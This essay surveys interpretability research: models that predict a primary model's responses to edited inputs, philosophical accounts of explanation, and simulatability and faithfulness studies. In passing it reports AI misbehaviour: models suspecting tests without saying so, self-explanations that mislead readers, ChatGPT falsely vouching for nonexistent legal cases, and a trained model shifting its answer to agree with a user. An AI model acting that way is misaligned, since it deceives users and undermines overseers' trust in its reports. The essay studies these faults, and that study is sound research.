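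A company that investigates odd replies every day could reach these numbers. But it may not need a trained interpreter, since Opus 4.8 ranked claims almost as well as the trained models without training on the primary model. In most such cases, it makes sense to try a few runs per edit first, then a ranking by a general model, and to train an interpreter only if neither is affordable.

### When access is limited or has ended

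Suppose a bank refused an applicant last year and has since deleted the loan model. Nobody can now test the application with an income of £45,000. An interpreter trained while the model was in use could still estimate the result. If the bank kept its records, someone could also estimate it by matching, which means comparing the applicant's decision with the one the old model made for a similar applicant who had the higher income. The bank could have avoided the problem by saving the model, so this argument for an interpreter applies mainly to outsiders, such as a regulator who can query a company's model for a month but can't copy it.

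The regulator has to rely on tests run during that month. If the interpreter correctly predicts 90 of 100 randomly chosen cases, its accuracy on cases of the same kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The test is much weaker evidence about its accuracy on new kinds of question.

An assessor model predicts whether another AI system will succeed at a task, without running it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes several designs. One receives ratings of how much a task demands in 18 respects and how hard its answer is to guess, then combines the votes of many small decision trees. Another receives an average of numerical representations of the task's words. A third is a language model fine-tuned on the text of the tasks.

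Assessors have a simpler job than most interpreters because they predict only success or failure and usually don't have to account for an edit. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) cites one study, covering more than 100 kinds of task, in which assessors outperformed the language models' own confidence, and another in which small language models predicted the performance of larger ones on certain tasks. However, *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for assessors, found that fine-tuned small language models could not compete with its other assessors.

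It is less clear that success on familiar tasks carries over to new ones. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examines how well one can tell in advance whether a language model will make good predictions from a dataset, such as predicting people's employment from their other survey answers. Performance varied greatly between tasks based on the same data, and success on fields the researchers could check often did not carry over to a field they could not. The models' ratings of their own skill at a task were also a comparatively unreliable guide. The study concludes that models need to be tested on each prediction task, not just on the general subject.

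*Beyond the high score* (2025) points to a similar weakness in assessors. Even in a simple assessor, the weight given to each feature of a task depends on which tasks the system has been tested on. If the difficult tasks in the training data were also long, the assessor may treat length as a sign of difficulty and misjudge short tasks that are difficult.

These results don't measure how well an interpreter's predictions about edits carry over, and in the experiments of Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models did improve on planted hints that their training hadn't covered. But the results do suggest that the regulator could use its month of access to leave a whole kind of change, such as changes to existing debt, out of the training and then test the interpreter on it. PredictaBoard does something similar with its assessors, which learn from one set of exam questions and are tested on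 both new questions from that set and a separate collection of reasoning tasks.

### When nobody knows what to change

Running the primary model tests only the inputs someone has thought to try. In one case from Karvonen and colleagues, a user asked for a short script introduction for the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected". Gemma wrote a story about an actor's secret charity work, with anonymous donations and a camp for disabled children. The word "Crew" caused this by leading Gemma to read "gave" as a charitable gift to particular people. Few readers would have thought to replace "Crew" with "Fans", but when the investigating agent did so, the charity story disappeared.

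A yes-or-no interpreter could rank a long list of automatically generated edits, but it may rank the right one low because that edit is surprising. When Opus 4.8 read only the conversation, it gave the change from "Crew" to "Fans" a 34% chance of mattering. After reading descriptions of Gemma's activations, it gave the change a 20% chance.

An interpreter that writes explanations could suggest the edit, but training interpreters to write explanations had mixed results, and a general language model can also suggest edits. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find an approximately correct cause, though they did not measure this. If they are right, the investigator will usually have to test no more than 100 edits, which the plan with three runs per edit can often do with little compute.

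### Predictions that nobody can check

If someone can run the primary model on the edited input, they can easily check a prediction of its response, but that is also when the prediction is least needed. A prediction could be most useful when nobody can run the model on that input, but then there is no actual response to check it against.

Screening many edits and searching for unknown causes avoid the dilemma, because the investigator uses the prediction only to decide what to run. If the interpreter wrongly recommends an edit, testing it reveals the mistake. If the interpreter overlooks an edit that matters, the investigator may not notice, but can test a random sample of the low-ranked edits to estimate how often such edits are missed. A regulator with limited access can partly avoid the dilemma by saving some runs to check the predictions that matter most.

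Once access to the primary model has ended, nobody can run it to check a prediction. Earlier tests can justify some trust in a prediction about the deleted loan model, but they can't confirm the answer for this applicant. A prediction about the review that the diner never wrote can't be checked directly either, because every available test uses a substitute for that review.

The answers to some questions about current language models are equally hard to check. Karvonen and colleagues point out that Anthropic's safety reports for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use activation-reading tools to investigate whether a model suspected a test without saying so. The reports mostly hedge these findings, because no one knows whether the model did suspect one.

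Karvonen and colleagues propose to practise on similar questions with known answers, so that success there can justify more trust on the hard ones. They acknowledge that this helps only to the extent that the causes people can test by editing a prompt overlap with the causes they want the tools to find. There is some reason for optimism, because many of their edits concern how the model interprets its input, such as an ambiguous headline, and suspecting a test is also a matter of interpretation. Even so, a long record of correct predictions about headlines and parameter names would be weak evidence for an interpreter's claim that a model behaved well because it suspected a test.

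## The argument that an accurate prediction is enough

Suppose an interpreter correctly predicts that the loan model would have made an offer at an income of £45,000. The applicant now knows something about why the loan model refused, even if nobody can follow the calculation behind the prediction. Cases like this suggest an argument that interpreters only have to be accurate:

1. What we want from an explanation of an output is to know how it depends on the input.
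2. Whether a claimed dependence holds is a fact about the primary model, and people can test it by changing the input and running the model.
3. The way someone arrived at the claim does not alter that fact.

If these premises are true, an accurate interpreter explains the primary model, however opaque its own workings are.

### Explanation without transparency

Doshi-Velez and colleagues provide legal support for this argument. They asked whether AI systems could give the kinds of explanation that American law already demands from people, and they think this is mostly feasible because an explanation is different from transparency. The law requires an explanation to show whether and how certain factors affected the decision. It doesn't require a description of the flow of bits through an AI system, just as people who explain a decision aren't expected to describe the signals between their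 neurons. If someone suspects that a loan model penalises applicants for their race, an investigator can change only the race and run the model again. If this shows that race played an improper role, the law requires no further information, and the company can keep its trade secrets.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat the explanation system as separate from the AI system, so they can imagine an industry that specialises in building explanation systems. Regulators could also require explanations to be faithful in a certain share of cases, or in certain contexts, rather than always. But the argument above goes further than they do, because their explanation system has to produce a "human-interpretable rule", such as "offer if the income is at least £45,000 and there are no missed payments", which a person can read and apply to other applications. An interpreter built from a large network may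 give only predictions, without such a rule.

The first premise has its best-known defence in the philosophy of science. Woodward (1997) argues that a good explanation does more than show that we should have expected an event. It also shows how the event would have differed under other conditions, and so answers what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height depends on how much water and fertiliser it receives:

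height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + U

Here a₁ is the height that each unit of water adds, a₂ is the height that each unit of fertiliser adds, and U stands for unknown influences. If a litre of water adds 2 centimetres, a plant that had received five more litres would be about 10 centimetres taller. The formula is not a law of nature, since it fails if, for instance, someone pours on most of the water on the last day of the growing season. Hitchcock and Woodward still count it as an explanation, though a shallow one, because it correctly gives the results of some changes to the water and fertiliser, even though it includes nothing about roots or cells. An accurate interpreter provides the same kind of information about a loan model.

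*Position* (Karimi, 2026) supports the claim that such dependences are facts. Explanation methods for AI often disagree, and many researchers blame this on the lack of a correct explanation to compare them with. Karimi replies that the system's causal structure is the correct explanation, although it may be hard to find. The effect of a single edit is often easy to find by running the primary model.

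Philosophers have also defended relying on calculations that nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that scientists may believe the results of a computer simulation, even though it has far too many steps for a person to check, if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. This is a form of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, one of the theory's founders, compared such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good too, while a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. Durán has since extended the view from simulations to algorithms in general. If the view is right, being unable to follow how an interpreter makes its predictions is not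 by itself a reason to reject them.

### What the Court of Justice said about credit scores

A European case comes close to the first premise. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. European data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. But it said the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

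An interpreter gives this kind of answer, but the judgment gives the argument only limited support. The Court's use of "could" leaves the decision to the Austrian court, and its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), uses equally cautious wording. The ruling entitles people to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied", and the facts of the case show why "actually" matters. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite. An interpreter's prediction would have to be true of the real assessment, and even then a court might ask for more. The judgment doesn't discuss predictions made by a second model.

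The Court also said the main purpose of such information is to let people contest the decision. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, doubts that statements about hypothetical inputs do this well, even when they are correct. Someone who learns what would have changed a decision does not learn the reasons for it or how reliable the procedure was, and so has to take the statement on authority. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents they must move house or give up alcohol to keep their child. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and could not ask why these changes matter.

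Part of the trouble in this example is that the system selects the hypothetical inputs, and Pamuk notes that existing methods usually return only a few. With an interpreter, the parents could ask their own questions, such as whether the decision would have been different in another neighbourhood, and a correct "yes" would give them something to contest. They would still not know how well the system recognises children in danger, because that requires evidence about what happened to children as well as knowledge of how the system's output depends on its input.

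### The flagpole and its shadow

Philosophers of science have long used a flagpole and its shadow to show that a perfect prediction can explain nothing. They developed the example as an objection to a theory Woodward describes in *Explanation*, that to explain a fact is to deduce it from a law of nature and true statements about the circumstances. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow 10 metres long on level ground. One can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, and this seems to explain the shadow well. But one can just as easily deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, and the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres high.

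Hitchcock and Woodward's account can deal with this case because it concerns what happens when someone intervenes. An intervention, in their sense, changes one thing and affects the outcome only through that change. If someone shines a lamp on the far half of the shadow, the shadow becomes shorter but the pole stays the same height, so calculating the pole's height from the shortened shadow would give the wrong answer. If someone instead saws the pole in half, the shadow shrinks as predicted.

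An interpreter could make the same mistake about the loan model. Suppose the loan model ignores how many years an applicant has spent in the current job, but applicants with long service usually earn more. An interpreter that looked only at years in the job would predict many real decisions correctly. It would fail if someone changed the years and left the income alone, because the loan model's decision would stay the same. Tests on edited inputs catch this error, which tests on ordinary applications may miss. The flagpole example is therefore a good reason to test interpreters on interventions, but it does not refute the claim that accurate predictions about interventions explain a model's decisions.

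The defence is weaker when the test uses approximate counterfactuals, such as a complaint about the food by another, harsher diner. This changes the writer as well as the food, so an interpreter could score well by learning the combined effect of bad food and harsh writers. Its estimate of the effect of food alone would then be wrong, so passing such a test does not fully rule out the shadow's mistake.

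### An exact copy of the primary model

Suppose the interpreter is an exact copy of the loan model, with the same weights. It answers a question about an income of £45,000 by processing the altered application, and it is right about every possible intervention. But someone who can't understand the loan model will understand the copy no better. If the copy counted as an explanation, the loan model would already be an explanation of itself, so accuracy alone does not make something an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* makes a similar point about bird guidebooks, which describe a species' appearance accurately but don't explain anything that interests biologists, such as how the species develops.

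The best reply distinguishes the copy from its answers. An applicant learns something from being told that the same application with £45,000 would have succeeded, even though the copy itself explains nothing. The applicant learns just as much whether that answer comes from the loan model, a copy or a different network. The smallest-change explanations of Wachter and colleagues, described earlier, come directly from runs of the primary model, and few people would reject them for that reason. On this reply, the argument's conclusion should be about correct answers rather than the interpreter as a whole.

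However, correct answers can be too numerous to help. If each of the four facts in a loan application can take ten values, there are 10,000 possible applications. A list of all 10,000 decisions would fully describe how the loan model's output depends on its input, but most readers would need someone to point out the pattern.

Philosophers disagree about what else an explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) reports that many of those who equate explanations with descriptions of mechanisms think even a correct relation between input and output lacks essential detail. A clinical trial, for example, can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. Others think that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. Michael Strevens starts with everything that influenced an event and removes whatever made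 no difference to whether it happened. The exact angle at which a stone hit a window may affect the pattern of the cracks, but if the window would have broken at other angles too, the angle is not part of the explanation of why it broke. By this standard the copy fails because it leaves nothing out. An interpreter would do better if it reported that income made a difference to the refusal and years in the job did not.

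Hitchcock and Woodward measure the depth of an explanation mainly by the range of changes under which it remains correct. A theory of how plants grow is deeper than the formula about water and fertiliser because it would still hold in conditions where the formula fails. If range were all that mattered, the copy would be a very deep explanation, since it remains correct under every change to the input. An explanation must therefore also let a person grasp how the output depends on the input, much as Doshi-Velez and colleagues require a rule that people can interpret. Experiments with readers can show whether they grasp this from an interpreter's answers.

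Some questions about a model are also not about how its output depends on its input. Suppose two loan models give the same decision on all 10,000 applications, but one calculates it and the other looks it up in a table. A perfect interpreter would give identical answers about both, so it would not reveal this difference to an engineer who wants to know how the models reach their decisions, perhaps because the bank plans to add a fifth question to the form. Karimi's own classification lists questions about a model's internal mechanisms separately from questions about why a decision would differ with another input. The first premise is therefore too broad. Knowing how the output depends on the input is one thing we want from an explanation, and for a refused applicant it may be the main one.

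### How 98% accuracy can hide failure

The second premise is harder to attack, at least where someone can still run the primary model. But testing claims one by one is different from reporting an average, which can hide a great deal. Suppose an investigator makes 10,000 edits, of which 200 change the primary model's output. The table compares three interpreters.

| Interpreter | Real changes found, of 200 | False alarms, of 9,800 | Accuracy |
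|---|---|---|---|
| Finds half of the changes | 100 | 100 | 98% |
| Always predicts "no change" | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Is right about 90% of changes and 90% of non-changes | 180 | 980 | 90% |

The interpreter that finds half of the changes makes 200 mistakes, because it misses 100 changes and predicts 100 that do not occur. The interpreter that always predicts "no change" misses all 200 changes, so it has the same accuracy even though it has learned nothing about what affects the primary model's responses. The third interpreter finds by far the most changes but has the lowest accuracy of the three.

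If half of the test edits changed the output, the interpreter that always predicts "no change" would score only 50%, and the third interpreter would score 90%. But a high score on this balanced test can hide many false alarms. Among the original 10,000 edits, the third interpreter predicts 1,160 changes, and only 180 of these (16%) are correct. This is acceptable for an investigator who will run each suspicious edit anyway, but it is a serious problem for a bank that passes the predictions on to its customers as explanations.

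Averages also count every mistake equally. If all 100 changes that the first interpreter misses are changes to the applicant's race, it will wrongly predict that race makes no difference in those 100 cases. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) discusses a related objection by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A face recognition program with an excellent record of identifying criminal suspects might wrongly identify an innocent person as a suspect. One mistake hardly affects the program's success rate, but Humphreys argues that it can be serious enough for us to stop regarding the program as reliable.

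Durán accepts that this is a real challenge for reliabilism. He answers that such errors occur when one of the indicators we based our trust on is inadequate, incorrect or missing. On this view, we should judge reliability by more than a success rate and be ready to revise the judgement if we find a gap in the evidence for it. For the interpreter that misses changes to race, the gap would be the lack of a separate test for race.

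Hitchcock and Woodward also require an explanatory relation to hold for all changes within some neighbourhood of the actual case. They construct a formula that agrees with Galileo's law of falling bodies at a few chosen heights but is wrong at the heights in between. They compare it to a broken watch, which shows the right time twice a day, and deny that it explains anything. An interpreter that is right about an income of £45,000 but wrong about £44,000 and £46,000 would not meet this requirement, even if £45,000 was the figure tested.

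None of this counts against treating a claimed dependence as a testable fact, since the investigator discovered the interpreters' mistakes by testing them. The argument's weak point is the word "accurate" in its conclusion. It needs to mean accurate about the kind of change in question, both when that change affects the output and when it does not.

### Explanations without access to the process

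The third premise, that the origin of a claim does not affect its truth, seems to conflict with a well-known criticism of language models. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, notes that when a language model explains an answer it has given, the explanation comes from another run of the model, which again chooses words one after another. A true explanation of the mechanism would draw on the training data, weights or activations that led to the answer. If the model can't draw on this information, Sarkar argues, its explanation cannot reflect that information, "accurately or otherwise".

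Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe, and he warns that people believe them. In one case, American lawyers used ChatGPT to write a legal brief that cited nonexistent court cases. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were in well-known legal databases.

Sarkar's argument doesn't necessarily rule out a separate interpreter. The interpreter normally has no access to the primary model's computation either, but it can get information about that model earlier, through training. An almanac can give the correct time of tomorrow's sunrise because astronomers calculated it from past observations. Similarly, an interpreter that learned from thousands of the loan model's recorded responses has information about the loan model in its weights. The fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B in the hint experiment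 learned about the original model in the same way.

Sarkar's own examples also allow for interpreters. He counts LIME as a true explanation method, although it uses only the primary model's outputs on altered inputs. He also accepts that people often explain things well by saying what would have happened otherwise, without describing any mechanism. His argument is therefore mainly about language models that explain themselves without special training. Even for these, "impossible" is too strong if it means the explanation can't be true. A statement can match a process by luck or from general knowledge, and the third premise only requires that the statement's truth does not depend on where it came from.

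The argument has more force against written explanations of how the primary model works inside. The records of the randomNum case support the claim that Gemma's answer depended on the parameter names. They give much less support to the claim that Gemma never worked through the arithmetic, because it could have done so and the names could then have overridden the result. An interpreter trained only on responses to edits may write the second claim as fluently as the first, but with much less basis in its training.

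### Untested claims and grounds for trust

A stronger objection is that when nobody has tested a claim, we can often judge it only by where it came from. Suppose two interpreters both correctly answer the same 500 questions about changes to income. One learned from applications in which all four facts varied, including debt, and the other from applications in which only income varied. If an applicant asks about having less debt, the test results give us no reason to prefer either interpreter, but the training records favor the first because only its training included changes in debt.

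Durán's example of the European rocket Ariane 5 shows how a good record can mislead. The rocket failed about 37 seconds after launch because of software reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a number representing horizontal velocity into a format that can't hold values above 32,767, and Ariane 5's flight produced a larger one. The software had worked on Ariane 4 and in the tests for Ariane 5, so its record didn't reveal the fault, but a formal check of the code would have. Engineers can't yet read the weights of a large interpreter as they would read such code.

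The reply is that a claim can be true even if no one has grounds to trust it. If the interpreter trained only on income predicts that less debt would have brought an offer, and the loan model would have made one, the claim is true despite the narrow training. The third premise is about whether the claim is true, so it still holds. But the applicant has little reason to believe the claim before someone checks it. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* points out that people who act on a computer's results can't responsibly just assume the results are correct, and have to justify their trust.

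This also limits how much reliabilism can support the argument. According to reliabilists, we don't have to follow every step of a process to trust its results, but our trust does depend on which process produced them. Most reliabilists require only that the process is in fact reliable. Durán and Formanek also want scientists to give reasons for the methods they use to establish its reliability, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Training a further model to explain the interpreter would raise the same difficulty.

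Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, and each has a counterpart for interpreters:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the intended calculation, and validation compares its results with measurements. For an interpreter, the measurements are the primary model's real responses.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build several different models and see whether they give the same result. One could train interpreters from different starting networks, although their agreement would mean little if they had all learned from the same faulty labels.
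- **Past successes and failures.** A record of earlier predictions helps if the new question resembles the old ones.
- **Expert knowledge.** Durán and Formanek consider this rather weak evidence by itself, because experts can have idiosyncratic views.

People can collect this evidence without reading the interpreter's weights, but they need to know which changes the tests covered and how the interpreters were made.

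The argument therefore holds for kinds of change that someone has tested well. If an interpreter has correctly answered many new questions about income, including enough where income mattered and enough where it did not, an applicant has good reason to believe its next answer about income. If that answer is true, it explains part of the decision, even if nobody can follow how the interpreter reached it. But the score on income is little evidence that the interpreter is right about debt, which the test did not cover. Someone would have to run the loan model, which would make the prediction unnecessary, or find independent evidence that what the interpreter learned also applies to debt.

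## Whether a reader learns anything from the interpreter

An interpreter can predict the loan model's decision on every application correctly and still teach an applicant very little. An applicant who learns only that an income of £45,000 would have led to an offer may not know what the model would do at £42,000, or at £45,000 with another missed payment. If the interpreter's output also included the rule that the model refuses everyone who has debts and earns less than £43,000, the applicant could work out many other decisions without asking again.

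Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps a reader predict the primary model's other outputs. The reader can be a person or another language model. Only the reader's predictions count, so an exact copy of the loan model has no simulatability for people who can't read its weights.

### Testing the reader twice

The usual test has two phases. The reader first sees an input, the primary model's output and a changed version of the input, and predicts the output on the changed version. Then the reader receives an explanation of the original output and predicts again. The explanation's worth is the gain:

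gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If a reader predicts 70 of 100 loan decisions correctly without explanations and 78 with them, the gain is 8 percentage points. Someone who tested the reader only with explanations might credit the explanations with all 78, although common sense about lending was enough for 70.

The test fails if the explanation gives away the answer. Suppose the reader has to predict the decision on one application and sees the sentence "I refused because the income was too low". The reader will correctly predict a refusal, even if the real reason was the debt. Researchers call this label leakage, where the label is the output to be predicted. An interpreter's prediction can also leak the label. Once the reader has seen the prediction that £45,000 would bring an offer, a question about £45,000 tests only whether the reader can repeat it.

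Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that three earlier studies had used the same inputs for the explanations and the test. In their own study, 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics gave more than 2,100 answers. The tasks were to predict whether a model would classify a film review as favourable and whether a model would classify a person as earning more than $50,000 a year. In one version of the test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other version, they predicted the model's outputs on edited inputs. Hase and Bansal balanced the cases where the model was right and wrong, so students couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

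Only two of the five kinds of explanation clearly helped in any comparison. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 points, from an average of 71% without explanations, though the true benefit could have been anywhere from 2 to 20 points. Explanations that pointed to a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 10 points, from an average of 63%. These were two successes in 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one at the usual threshold for significance. Students' ratings of the explanations did not appear to predict how much the explanations helped with edited inputs.

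### Convincing explanations that mislead

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, studied the explanations language models give for their own answers. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca. GPT-4 said yes, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also thinks pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, GPT-4 said it is not. The explanation was factually correct but would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers such questions.

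For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions. Paid annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and used their own general knowledge where it left a gap. The researchers dropped the questions without an implied answer and calculated two scores from the rest:

precision = share of these questions to which the primary model gives the implied answer

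generality = 1 − average similarity between two of these questions

Suppose an explanation implies answers to six out of ten questions, and the model gives five of those answers. The explanation's precision is 5/6, or 83%. If all six questions are about pork dishes in Casablanca, their average similarity might be 0.8, so generality would be only 0.2. An explanation that implied answers about many foods and countries would score higher.

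On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80% for both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. Reasoning that a model wrote before its answer did not substantially outperform an explanation written afterwards. Precision also did not correlate with plausibility, which is how factually correct and coherent people find an explanation. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore leave their precision unchanged.

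The 80% is hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues did not measure how well readers could predict without the explanations. Their method does at least separate good explanations from very bad ones. When they forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected, precision was 38%, compared with 83% for its normal explanations of the same kind.

### Replacing people with language models

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so later benchmarks used language models as readers. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 predict how two small language models would answer yes-or-no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. The questions had no objectively right answer, so GPT-4 could not predict the responses just by knowing the facts. For each question, GPT-4 saw ten similar questions with the primary model's answers, with or without explanations.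 The test questions included details that appeared in none of the examples.

None of the four kinds of explanation reliably improved the predictions. The benchmark's main error measure compares the predicted probability of "yes" with the real one, and 0 is perfect. For one primary model, the average error was 0.10 without explanations and 0.09 or 0.10 with them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations and between 0.08 and 0.10 with them.

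GPT-4 predicted better when it had a good explanation. Mills and colleagues replaced the primary model with a simple formula. Telling GPT-4 roughly which details mattered and in which direction cut its error from 0.54 to 0.30, and giving it the formula's weights cut the error to 0.16.

Ten people also made predictions for part of the benchmark, and explanations made no clear difference to their overall results either. Some kinds of explanation did help people predict hiring decisions, which GPT-4 predicted equally well without explanations. GPT-4 also did better than people on almost every task. Mills and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is more likely to make a useful explanation look useless than the reverse.

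Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) showed in *ConSim* how a reader's own ability can hide an explanation's value. They tested explanations that list the concepts a classifier relies on, mainly with the language model GPT-4o-mini as the reader. When the classifier's labels had their real names, such as "Surgeon", explanations made no measurable difference, apparently because GPT-4o-mini could do the classifier's task itself and ignore them. When the researchers renamed the labels "Class_0" and so on, explanations clearly helped.

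The experiments with GPT-4o-mini covered 24,560 settings and cost about $7, less than Hase and Bansal paid one student for half an hour. Three language models ranked the explanation methods similarly, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank them the same way. A test without people also can't show which explanations people misread, or whether they make people too confident.

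### More confidence, little more accuracy

Two studies from 2026 illustrate both problems. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth used language models and people as readers in the two-phase test. Three primary models answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. The readers then predicted the models' answers to follow-up questions, which the researchers created in seven ways, such as replacing a key word or adding background facts.

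Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker of two language-model readers by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The 28 human participants, who saw only GPT-4's explanations, improved from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, though Hong and Roth count it as an improvement. The more striking finding is that participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale while their accuracy hardly changed.

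Part of the difference between people and language models may come from the procedure. The participants had to guess every time, whereas the language models first decided whether they could infer an answer. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time on questions with added background facts. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model probably often declined to answer, and part of its gain with explanations may come from answering more often. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's prediction matched theirs only about 60% of the time.

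Some explanations also led people away from correct predictions. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs and inferred that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous, but the comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer.

In the other study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used GPT-5-mini as the reader to compare several kinds of explanation. The primary models were three small language models that answered questions about short passages, and the hypothetical input was another question about the same passage. Some explanations came from a program that alters parts of the input to find out which ones influence the answer. A fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", turned the program's results into words. The primary models wrote the other explanations. The table shows the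 percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Influential text, rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

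The fluent rewriting helped far less than the stiff template that quoted a whole sentence, perhaps because the rewriting dropped useful wording. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its benefit may have depended little on which model produced it. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average, about nine tenths of the 20.3-point improvement from those models' own reasoning.

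Leakage may also account for some of the gain. In one of the paper's examples, the reader had to predict the primary model's answer to a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The reasoning it received stated that the passage did not mention such an office, which nearly reveals that the model would decline to answer. Hong and Roth reply that reasoning also helped when they used it to train a small model to imitate the primary model, which leakage alone would not easily explain.

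### How much the gain depends on who explains

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined the same question in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using 18 models from the very small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The inputs described patients, employees and others, mostly from real records, and the models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each hypothetical input was another case that differed from the original in at most two facts. Five language models served as readers for 7,000 pairs of inputs.

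Readers who already predict well have less room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the earlier example, where accuracy rose from 70% to 78%, the normalised gain is 0.08/0.30, or 27%. The models' explanations of their own answers raised the readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations helped on average, but the normalised gain varied by topic, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes cases.

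The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. The normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. The drops for the other three families were between these two. Mayne and colleagues see the drop as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making, and its consistency across families supports this view. But explanations from a different family still provided roughly 90% of the benefit. Most of what the readers learned, such as which symptoms usually matter in a diagnosis, could therefore have come from another capable model.

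Although the explanations improved predictions on average, about 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, led all five readers to a wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

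Readers can make wrong predictions even when the explanation is sound, because a language model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore objects to faithfulness tests that treat a single run as definitive. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for two models. A reader who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, while the real readers reached 36%. For Gemma-3-27B the figures were 91% and 35%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100% for both models.

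### Training explanations to help a reader

If a reader's accuracy can measure an explanation, it can also serve as a training goal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained language models to write reasoning that helps another model predict their answers. They trained the primary model itself, but one could train a separate interpreter with the same goal. Their method works as follows:

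1. The primary model answers a question, with its reasoning written out, and also answers a changed version of the question.
2. A second language model reads the original question, reasoning and answer, and predicts the answer to the changed version.
3. If the prediction is wrong, the primary model rewrites its reasoning, up to ten times, until the reader gets it right.
4. Training makes the helpful reasoning more likely and the unhelpful reasoning less likely.

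The researchers first used planted hints, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. The reader had to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had changed the model's answer. They scored the reader with

score = √(share of real influences found × share of other cases correctly dismissed)

so a reader who always blamed the hint would score 0. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the score rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On one of them, the reader found 87% of real influences after training, up from 12%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the other cases. One trained model worked out that eating a husband's last donut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its answer "to align with your perspective", because the user had suggested otherwise.

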